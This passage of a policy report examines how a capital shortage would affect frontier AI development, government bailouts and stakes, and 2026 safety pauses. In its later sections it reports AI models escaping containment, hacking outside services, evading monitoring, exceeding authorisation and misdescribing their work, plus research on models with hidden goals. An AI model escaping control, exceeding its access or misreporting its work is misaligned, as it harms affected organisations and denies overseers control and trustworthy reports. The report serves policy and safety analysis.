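Hyperscalers would be the last to be affected. If nobody would lend to them, they could cut capital spending until their operating cash covered it. A company with operating cash of 100 and capital spending of 110 would have to cut that spending by only about 9 percent. Their other businesses would still pay for many data centres, though a recession that reduced advertising and shopping would hurt those businesses too. Some governments might also offer guarantees or buy shares.

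### What would shrink

Plans for new data centres would shrink first. A developer can postpone an empty site cheaply, and lenders can refuse a loan before anyone orders the chips. A half-built data centre is harder to abandon because much of the money has already been spent. Spending would therefore continue for a year or more after lenders lost interest, and the shortage of new computing capacity would appear later.

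A shortage of capital would next affect large training runs, though the contracts complicate this. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Of that, $2.4 billion served paying customers and at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and the company's own use. Each dollar spent on computing for customers brought in almost $7 of revenue, while research brought in none immediately. A company that needed cash and had customers waiting would be tempted to move computing from research to customers.

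An AI company short of capital could save money for a few months by skipping a model, but it might then lose its customers to a competitor that hadn't skipped one. According to Grandhi, models less than six months old generated more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter.

If customers left instead, training might even increase for a while. Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing whether it uses it or not, so it would save almost nothing by not using the machines, unless it could rent them to someone else. Researchers could use the spare capacity for training at almost no extra cost. This would last until the company could no longer make the payments. Under American bankruptcy law, it could then ask a court to let it drop the contracts, and the suppliers would have to claim their losses alongside other creditors.

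Research staff cost much less than computing. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September. At a guess of $1 million each a year, they would cost $5.3 billion, compared with the $70.7 billion Anthropic owes under computing contracts in the next year. Dismissing a fifth would save about $1 billion a year. More people might leave because of falling share prices than through dismissals, since AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares. Staff who test models for danger may be especially likely to lose their jobs, because their work brings in little revenue.

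The chips already in data centres would keep working even if their owners went bankrupt. Suppose a neocloud pays $30,000 for a chip, rents it out 80 percent of the time for four years, and spends 40 cents an hour on electricity and upkeep. Ignoring interest, it has to charge $1.47 an hour to break even. If it goes bankrupt and someone buys the chip for $10,000, the new owner has to charge only 76 cents. A shortage of capital could therefore make it much cheaper to use existing models, including for crime, while making the next generation harder to build.

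But the new owner would not have to pass on the saving. Anthropic says its customers already want more computing than it can supply, and while that remains true, rents can stay high whatever the owner paid for the chips. Rents would fall a long way only if demand fell too.

### Earlier collapses

Funding for AI has collapsed before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not produced the major effects its researchers had promised, and the government cut support at most universities. It did not start a large new program until 1983, when it was worried about Japanese competition. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA turned towards projects with clear military uses and ended a program worth about $3 million a year for speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA began spending heavily on AI again in 1983.

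British AI research therefore lost about ten years of generous funding, but the field advanced elsewhere. During the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that used several hundred rules to recommend treatment for blood infections. Programs like it, called expert systems, became the basis of the commercial boom of the 1980s.

That boom ended around 1987. Companies had bought special computers to run Lisp, the main programming language for AI, but the market for these machines collapsed when ordinary workstations became just as good for less money. Expert systems also proved expensive to keep up to date. DARPA cut its AI spending at about the same time, and Japan ended its large program in 1992 without reaching its main goals. Funding remained scarce into the mid-1990s or later.

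It is hard to say how much this second collapse delayed AI. AT&T's telephone business funded Bell Labs, where Yann LeCun and his colleagues were training neural networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, and banks were using such networks to read cheques in the 1990s. Neural networks did not take over the field until after 2012, partly because they needed faster chips and far more data than anyone had in 1990, and more funding would have met only part of that need.

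Early AI research was also cheap. A professor who lost a grant could continue with a student and the university's computer, and many did. Nobody can train a frontier model that way, so a shortage of capital would slow the development of the largest models more directly than the funding cuts of the 1970s slowed new ideas.

The finances of the telecom crash of 2000 to 2002 are closer to today's. Telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre because many in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko measured it at AT&T and found that it was doubling about once a year. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent customers money to buy their equipment, much as chip companies now invest in AI developers, and lost heavily when those customers failed. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 and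 WorldCom in July. American telecom investment roughly halved between 2000 and 2003.

Internet use kept growing. The US Federal Communications Commission counted about 7 million high-speed lines at the end of 2000 and 28 million at the end of 2003. The fibre was still in the ground, and new owners had bought much of it for a small fraction of what it had cost. A Singaporean company, for example, paid $250 million for 61.5 percent of Global Crossing, which had listed $22 billion of assets. The crash held back construction for three or four years and equipment makers' laboratory research for longer, but it barely slowed use of the technology.

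AI chips don't stay useful for as long as fibre-optic cables. A cable can carry traffic for decades, and new equipment at each end can increase its capacity, while a chip becomes uncompetitive within several years as better ones appear. AI companies would still have plenty of usable machines after a two-year halt in construction, but not after a ten-year halt.

### How much AI would slow

Banks did not expect a collapse in lending. According to UA.News, Bank of America expected AI-related borrowing to grow by 31 percent in 2027, to $685 billion, and then drop to $531 billion in 2028, still slightly more than in 2026. Goldman Sachs forecast $440 billion of hyperscaler debt in 2027 and another $300 billion for individual projects. Both banks earn fees from arranging such loans, so they have some incentive to be optimistic.

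Forecasters disagree more about what less money would do to the models. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measured the tasks that AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. They argued that this length grows at a rate proportional to the growth of computing. If it had been doubling every six months, halving the growth rate of computing would make it double once a year. Using OpenAI's projections of its computing, they calculated that AI would reliably complete month-long tasks about seven years later than the past trend suggests. Those projections assumed slower growth but no shortage of money, so a shortage could mean a longer delay.

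Eth and Davidson take a very different view in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), arguing that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, better software could speed up progress even without new chips. This would require each doubling of total research effort to more than double what the same chips can do, and they think the limited evidence suggests that it might. If so, a shortage of capital could delay this acceleration by years if it came before AI had automated most of the research, but would do little to slow it after that.

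The two forecasts differ mainly because Whitfill and his colleagues assume that improving software also takes more computing, because researchers have to test their ideas in experiments. Anthropic's prospectus has evidence for both views. It says that Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, so AI is already doing a large part of the work. But Anthropic also used about two-thirds of its computing for training, research and internal purposes, which it probably wouldn't have done if good ideas and fast programmers were enough to improve its software.

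## Who would take over the bill for frontier AI

If private investors stopped paying for frontier AI, the work could continue at its present scale only if someone else paid. The most likely funders are governments and the hyperscalers, which already supply AI developers with computing power and own stakes in them. Both have reasons to pay that ordinary shareholders lack: a hyperscaler wants to keep a large customer, and a government may want models for its armed forces or fear losing its lead to a rival country. A developer that investors had abandoned might therefore survive, and any dangers from its work might continue.

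### Cloud companies and chip suppliers

In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI and Nvidia committed $30 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Part of such an investment may come as cloud credits, which let a developer use the investor's computers without paying cash. Long contracts also tie investors to developers. When Microsoft and OpenAI reorganised their partnership in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with about 27 percent of OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose a huge customer as well as its stake.

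Cloud credits can cost the investor much less than their face value. Suppose a cloud company gives a developer credits worth 100 in exchange for shares. If another customer would have paid 100 to use the same machines, the credits cost the cloud company 100. If the machines would have stood idle, the credits cost it only the extra electricity and upkeep, perhaps 30. More machines stand idle in a slump, so credits are cheapest to give when a developer is most likely to need them. But the developer can't pay its staff with credits, and the cloud company still has to repay any money it borrowed to buy the machines.

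A large cloud company could also take over a failed developer's work. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had raised about $1.5 billion but had few paying customers. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Microsoft has the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032, so it could probably keep selling them if OpenAI collapsed. Elon Musk's xAI has already merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, which has other income.

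Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also build their own models, so they could let a rival fail, hire its best researchers and take its customers without paying its debts. This would hurt the rival's shareholders, but the research would continue under another employer, much as Uber's self-driving work continued at Aurora.

The hyperscalers have limited money to rescue an AI developer. By autumn 2026 they were already spending more on construction and equipment than their operations brought in. A fall in demand large enough to ruin OpenAI would also leave many of their own data centres half empty. Few companies could buy OpenAI at anything near its November valuation of $1.25 trillion, and competition authorities might block those that could. Nobody can buy Anthropic without its founders' consent while they hold most of the votes. A hyperscaler is therefore more likely to rescue part of a developer,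 such as its staff and its best-selling model, than to take on all its contracts.

### Four ways a government can pay

People often use "bailout" or "nationalisation" for any public money that reaches an AI company, but governments can pay in very different ways.

| Instrument | What the government provides | When it loses money | Its power over the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | payment for a service it uses | if the service is not worth the price | terms of use, and refusing the next order |
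| Loan guarantee | a promise to repay lenders | if the borrower defaults | conditions in the loan agreement |
| Equity stake | cash for shares, unless the company donates them | if it paid for shares that lose value | votes, if the shares carry any |
| Nationalisation | compensation for the owners, then whatever the company needs | if the company never earns that money back | full control |

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed purchase contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The full $200 million would equal only 0.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so contracts of this size could not replace investors.

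Loan guarantees are the easiest way for the US government to provide a lot of money, because American budget rules count only the expected loss. If the government guarantees $100 billion of loans and expects to lose 10 percent, Congress has to budget only $10 billion. If it bought $100 billion of shares instead, it would normally have to budget the full amount. Taxpayers could still lose far more than $10 billion on the guarantees, because the companies most likely to need them would all fail in the same crash.

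Foreign governments are also investing. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) lists MGX, a state-backed fund from Abu Dhabi, among the investors in OpenAI's November round. Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, put $3 billion into xAI. These governments don't regulate American developers, so they would influence the developers' safety much less than their share prices.

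### OpenAI's "backstop"

In a letter dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked the White House for two kinds of help (Lehane, 2025). He wanted grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of the materials and equipment that data centres need, such as copper and transformers, and he wanted AI data centres to qualify for a tax credit that Congress had created for semiconductor factories. That credit is worth 35 percent of qualifying spending, so if construction ran over budget, it would also cover 35 percent of the extra spending. The letter did not ask the government to guarantee OpenAI's own debts. OpenAI had come closer to that in a September white paper, which recommended federal guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips, according to PYMNTS.

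Nine days after the letter, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, went further, telling a *Wall Street Journal* reporter that OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance its chips. Tom's Hardware quotes her describing a "backstop" or guarantee that would make the financing possible. When the reporter asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly", according to The Blaze. That night she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". Altman added that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, ITPro reports. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said that the country had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would replace it. By 7 November officials were ruling out a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's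 *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, suggested in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025) that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that Washington would have to rescue it. She wrote that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar it made. She also wrote that OpenAI wanted guarantees under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its data centres, but Lehane had proposed using that law to help manufacturers. Her objection to the tax credit was better founded, because that money would go directly to data centres.

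### Shares for the public

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 percent of Intel, a struggling chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded to the company. It received no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. By December 2026 the government had stakes in 41 companies, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato analyst Tad DeHaven told CBS News in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* that the government had acquired them without Congress's approval. Earlier administrations usually bought shares during a war or financial crisis, after Congress had approved.

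As of February, the government had committed about $10 billion to all its stakes in companies, mostly to Intel. Anthropic must pay about seven times as much under its computing contracts in the year to September 2027. A president would almost certainly need money from Congress to take over a bill of that size.

The proposed public stake in OpenAI is a different arrangement, which Altman first suggested to Trump in early 2025. By June 2026, officials and executives were discussing whether AI companies might voluntarily hand over shares, with the returns going to public purposes such as dividends for citizens, according to Fortune (2026). Trump announced a meeting with all the big companies to discuss the idea before they had heard about the meeting, according to NOTUS's *Trump's Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. Mint reports that news emerged in July that Altman had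 discussed giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI and wanted other leading developers to put similar stakes into the same public fund.

At OpenAI's November valuation, a 5 percent stake was worth $62.5 billion. But OpenAI would receive nothing for donated shares, so the plan would not pay for any computing. It might still make a later rescue more likely. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* points out that a government with shares in AI companies would have a direct incentive to bail them out with taxpayers' money when they got into trouble.

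Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own much more. In June he announced a bill that would make OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay a one-time 50 percent tax in shares (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). The government would get votes and board seats, and citizens would receive the returns as direct payments. An owner of half the votes can block almost any decision, so this would come close to nationalisation.

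Trump has also talked about stakes in other companies. When *TIME* asked him about OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might" (Stan (2026), *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In late November he said it was "probably not too late" to take part of Nvidia. White House officials wanted the remark taken seriously, but he had not raised the idea with the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia did not need government aid (Townhall, *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026)). In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had opposed both part-ownership and nationalisation of AI companies (BOL News, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*).

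| Measure | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts with four AI developers | signed in July 2025 |
| 10 percent of Intel | agreed in August 2025, with no new law |
| Tax credit for AI data centres | proposed by OpenAI in October 2025 |
| Federal backstop for OpenAI's chips | only said, then withdrawn, in November 2025 |
| Half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | proposed by Sanders in June 2026 |
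| 5 percent of OpenAI | discussed by July 2026, no public terms |
| Stake in Anthropic | only said, in October 2026 |
| Stake in Nvidia | only said, in November 2026 |

### The regulator as shareholder

A government that owns shares in a company loses money when it restricts that company. Suppose a safety rule would cut the value of a $1,250 billion developer by a fifth, or $250 billion. A government with 5 percent of the shares would lose $12.5 billion, and one with half would lose $125 billion.

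But the US government already has a financial interest in every profitable company, because it taxes profits at 21 percent. If the share price reflects profits after tax, a fall of $250 billion implies that the government will eventually collect about $66 billion less in tax. The 5 percent stake would increase that loss by only about a fifth.

The stake matters more when a company's loss is a competitor's gain. If the developer's customers moved to an equally profitable competitor, the competitor's taxes would replace the lost ones, but the government's shares would still lose value. A small stake therefore gives a government a stronger reason to favour one company than to go easy on the whole industry. DeHaven compares a government in this position to a referee with a personal stake in one of the teams. Altman's idea of a fund with shares in every leading developer would remove much of this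 favouritism, but any rule that made AI less profitable would then reduce the value of the whole fund.

Paying dividends to citizens would also give voters a reason to oppose such rules, because they would notice if their cheques got smaller. Trump said of the plan that Americans would benefit from AI's success and "they're going to like it better".

The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress broke it up in 1974 partly for that reason. The US government already has another such conflict over Nvidia's chips, even without owning shares in the company. It restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China for security reasons, but since January 2026 it has also required a share of the proceeds from the sales it approves. Mint puts that share at an estimated 15 to 20 percent.

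A government that pays can also set conditions. It could require outside testing before paying for a training run, or refuse to fund work it considered too dangerous. It can also have control without a share of the profits. The U.S. government has a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some of the company's decisions. A similar share in an AI developer would create much less conflict of interest than ordinary stock.

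But these powers are only useful to a government that wants to restrict AI. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Trump made this promise in September. In May he had scrapped an order for a 90-day government review of new models after Sacks, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that it would slow American developers against China. In June he signed a version with a voluntary review of up to 30 days. Some of his officials wanted stricter oversight, including Bessent, who feared AI-led attacks on banks, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Trump's government owned no part of OpenAI or Anthropic, but rivalry with China was still enough to limit regulation.

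### For and against public money

Sanders argues for public ownership on the grounds that AI developers built their models on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth should benefit everyone. Board seats would also give the public a say in decisions that a few founders now make. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, asked in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (2025) what the public should expect if the government helped to pay for AI.

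Opponents on the left say an AI bailout would repeat the bank rescues of 2008. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that President Obama's government suffered for years because voters thought it had saved the bankers and left ordinary people to fend for themselves. They want Democrats to refuse to bail out the AI industry. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a bailout. Opponents on the right object to government power. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, warns that government stakes in companies would concentrate even more power in Washington, and DeHaven calls such stakes antithetical to free enterprise. The AI critic Gary Marcus objects on commercial grounds, arguing that foreign customers would not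 trust an AI company that the US government partly owned.

This opposition resembles the alliance of conservatives and environmentalists that ended Clinch River, and it may be stronger, because a rescue would need new money that nobody yet depends on. But the two sides might not always vote together. Opponents of bailouts on the left could accept Sanders's plan, which would give the public half of each company without paying the company's bills, but those on the right could not.

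### State money and share listings in China

Chinese developers can turn to national and local governments for money. In January 2025 China set up a national fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, to invest in AI. That March, state-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu each put money into Zhipu, the developer now called Z.AI. Several cities also give AI companies vouchers to spend on computing power. Local officials want the jobs and prestige that a successful developer brings, much as American legislators want a laboratory in their district.

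Local support has limits. The chipmaker Wuhan Hongxin planned a 128 billion yuan factory with local backing but ran out of money, and in 2021 it dismissed its staff without having made any chips commercially. Frontier AI has also outgrown the national fund. According to The Straits Times, DeepSeek was close to raising at least 80 billion yuan in the autumn of 2026, more than the whole fund contained when it began.

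China's government can also influence when developers raise money from the public. In November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the country's securities regulator had informally told investment banks to pause new share listings. Regulators in mainland China and Hong Kong had also asked banks to bring better companies to market. Moonshot AI still planned to raise up to $5 billion in Hong Kong early in 2027, and DeepSeek was considering a listing too. A long pause would make such companies depend more on private investors and the state. It could slow a dangerous developer as well as a weak one, but nothing in these reports suggests that regulators were acting on safety concerns.

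### How soft the budget already is

A soft budget constraint depends on what developers and lenders expect, so a government can create one without signing anything. In 2025 the Trump administration said it would not rescue AI companies. But lenders may not believe that, as in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, and Congress has changed its mind about a rescue before. On 29 September 2008 the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue of the banks. Share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later. That December the Senate blocked a rescue of the carmakers, but President Bush lent them money from the bank fund anyway. The government came to own 61 percent of General Motors and lost more than $10 billion on the company.

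Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argues that no technology company is too big to fail and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. He is right that an AI developer differs from a bank, because a failed developer's customers can switch to another model, whereas a bank's failure may make depositors at other banks rush to withdraw their money. But this distinction was more convincing in 2025, before AI companies and their suppliers had borrowed so much more. On 20 November 2026, a sell-off in AI shares pulled the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, down 3.7 percent (Los Angeles Times, *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies*, 2026). The US government might let OpenAI fail and still rescue the lenders and suppliers its failure damaged.

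Lenders did not seem to be counting on a rescue that autumn. They demanded about 17 percent on CoreWeave's ordinary bonds, and would have accepted far less if they had expected the government to repay them. OpenAI could not quickly raise even the reduced sum it asked for. So the neoclouds still have a fairly hard budget constraint. The largest developers have a softer one, because Amazon, Nvidia and other suppliers have the money and a commercial reason to fund them again, but only while the suppliers' own finances remain sound.

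A federal loan guarantee like the ones for the Vogtle reactors would ease the financial constraint on AI developers much more than a donated stake would, because lenders would no longer have to consider whether a developer could repay them.

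## What would make risky AI development possible to stop or redirect

Without government guarantees, lenders have reason to be careful with AI companies, but they care about repayment, not danger. They would rather lend to a profitable developer with weak safeguards than to a cautious one that loses money. A company trying to save money may also cut its safety staff. In March 2023, while cutting 10,000 jobs and investing billions of dollars in OpenAI, Microsoft dismissed the last members of a team that advised its engineers on the ethics of AI products, the newsletter Platformer reported. Microsoft kept a separate office that set its rules for AI.

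### The overhang argument

A funding crash might also be followed by a sudden jump in what AI can do. Suppose investors refuse to pay for larger training runs for two years, while chips and software keep improving. When funding returns, a developer could skip several steps and train a model far more capable than any before it. AI researchers call this unused potential an overhang. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman gave reducing the overhang as a reason to prefer building powerful AI sooner, because progress would then be more gradual.

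The size of the jump depends on what continues during the halt. Suppose in a normal year developers double their spending on the largest training run, each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing, and better methods make each unit of computing three times as useful.

| During the two years | Useful computing in the next large run, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| No halt | 71 times, reached in several steps |
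| Halt, but chips and methods improve and spending then catches up | 71 times, in one step |
| Halt, but chips and methods improve and spending restarts at its old level | 18 times, in one step |
| Halt, and only chips improve | 2 times, in one step |

Even the largest jump only takes developers to where they would have been anyway. They will have missed the models in between, which might have revealed problems while the problems were still small, but everyone will have had two more years to prepare.

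A real crash would probably produce a smaller jump, because chipmakers and researchers depend on the same investors and would slow down too. A developer would also need time to build a larger data centre and fix the faults that appear only in larger training runs. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts, found no clear precedent for such a jump.

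The extra time is most useful if researchers can spend it making AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology in bacteria. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, because current models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand. Researchers need jobs and computers to do this work. A planned pause can provide both, whereas a crash might put them out of work and leave cheap chips for whoever resumes AI development first.

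### Stops for safety in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work because of danger, although no lender or regulator had forced them to.

| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | attack on Hugging Face in July | some training of models meant for release | two weeks | smaller runs first, the largest on 28 August |
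| OpenAI, September | a model reached the internet | training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | restart on 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | poor results in internal tests | public release | permanent for that version | version 6.2 by 26 November |
| Anthropic, summer | break-ins during cyber tests | outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | several weeks | further cyber incident disclosed in September |
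| Anthropic, from November | no incident | first stage of training its next model | at least six weeks | restart planned for January |

Fortune (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused research jobs in which its frontier models could run code. For models it planned to release, it also suspended reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It spent two weeks attacking its own research systems to find weaknesses and extending its monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

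The repairs were not enough to contain a research model that, on 20 September, found a gap in the filters around its training environment and got limited access to the internet. The kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). During the pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training.

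OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to approve its restart of frontier AI training. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

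OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to work more independently and not give up easily. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it described its work to users (The Citizen, *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*). OpenAI cancelled the October release but could still use the underlying model for further training (Origo, *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki*, 2026). By 26 November it had released Astra 6.2 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*). Cancelling 6.1 therefore held back a product for about two months but did not end the line of research.

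In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, announced the summer pauses shown in the table.

Anthropic's next stop was longer and did not follow an incident. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people want). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from making models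 more capable to safety projects. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reports that it has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei says he will extend the delay if security is not good enough by January.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

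Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These are uncertain forecasts from the group's own model. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because a company could lose its lead in six weeks even if the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

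Outsiders also can't easily check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. But the post still argues that Anthropic did postpone something, because the October prospectus had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

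Financial pressure did not prevent any of these pauses. OpenAI paused its training in September while asking investors for $30 billion. Anthropic had plenty of cash, and its founders held enough votes to ignore impatient shareholders. But all the pauses of known length lasted days or weeks, so they don't show what either company would do if safety required it to give up a year of progress.

### Promises to pause and calls to slow down together

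Anthropic had promised in its safety policy since 2023 that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in a new version, in force from 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

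Competitors and the public had reason to doubt Anthropic's old promise to pause, because keeping it could hurt the company more than breaking it. A bank's announcement that it will never pay a second instalment has the same weakness. Anthropic is more honest about this in its new policy, but the policy also excuses it from pausing in a close race, when developers have the most reason to cut corners.

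Staff and executives have since asked for ways to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to do this. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei proposed placing external evaluators inside each company, then setting common limits among democratic countries, then holding talks with authoritarian governments. He thinks companies will need government support because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult.

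OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, hours after Amodei's November essay. The proposal calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each new threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It says the September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it often doesn't know whether other developers follow comparable standards.

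Lifland thinks this is too little. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He expects making very advanced AI safe to take many years, much longer than the American lead. Amodei rejects a full pause because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead, and he believes AI can be built safely and will bring great benefits. They disagree mostly about how long the safety work will take. An American slowdown might be enough if the work takes a year or two, but if it takes ten, other countries would have to slow down too.

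### Making a stop cheaper or harder to avoid

The companies that paused in 2026 could restart whenever they chose. Contracts and laws can reduce the losses from stopping, or require approval to continue. Governments and companies have tried several such tools on other technologies.

Concorde's treaty had no exit clause, but American defence contracts usually let the government end a project at any time by paying for the work already done. In January 1991 the Defense Department stopped the Navy's A-12 stealth aircraft, which was late and over budget. Work ended immediately, though the lawsuit over who owed what lasted until 2014. A computing contract could similarly let an AI developer suspend payments if an independent review found a safety problem. On a contract worth $10 billion a year, a 5 percent chance each year of a six-month suspension would cost the supplier an average of $250 million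 a year, or 2.5 percent of the price. It would cost less if the supplier could rent the machines to someone else. Researchers could test whether such clauses work by comparing how long projects with and without them continue after the first serious call to stop.

Drug trials offer a good model for tying money to safety tests. In a large trial, an independent board sees the results before the company does and can recommend stopping. In December 2006 one such board told Pfizer that 82 patients taking torcetrapib, a heart drug, had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the program but ended it almost at once. It also had a commercial reason to stop, because regulators were very unlikely to approve the drug.

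METR now has evaluators at Anthropic, but they would have more power if the company could not start its next training run without their approval. Researchers can measure how good evaluators are by planting faults for them to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could query the model but could not see its training data or internal workings. This supports Amodei's case for giving evaluators roughly the access employees have.

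An expiry date on a permit forces someone to decide whether to renew it. French reactors lost their permits after two idle years, so ministers had to reconsider Superphénix in 1992, though they later gave it a new permit. Renewals can also become routine. The Price-Anderson cap on nuclear liability was due to last ten years, but Congress has since extended it to 2065. Permission to use a frontier model inside a company could expire every few months unless evaluators renewed it. If they renewed nearly every permit unchanged, the expiry date would have little effect.

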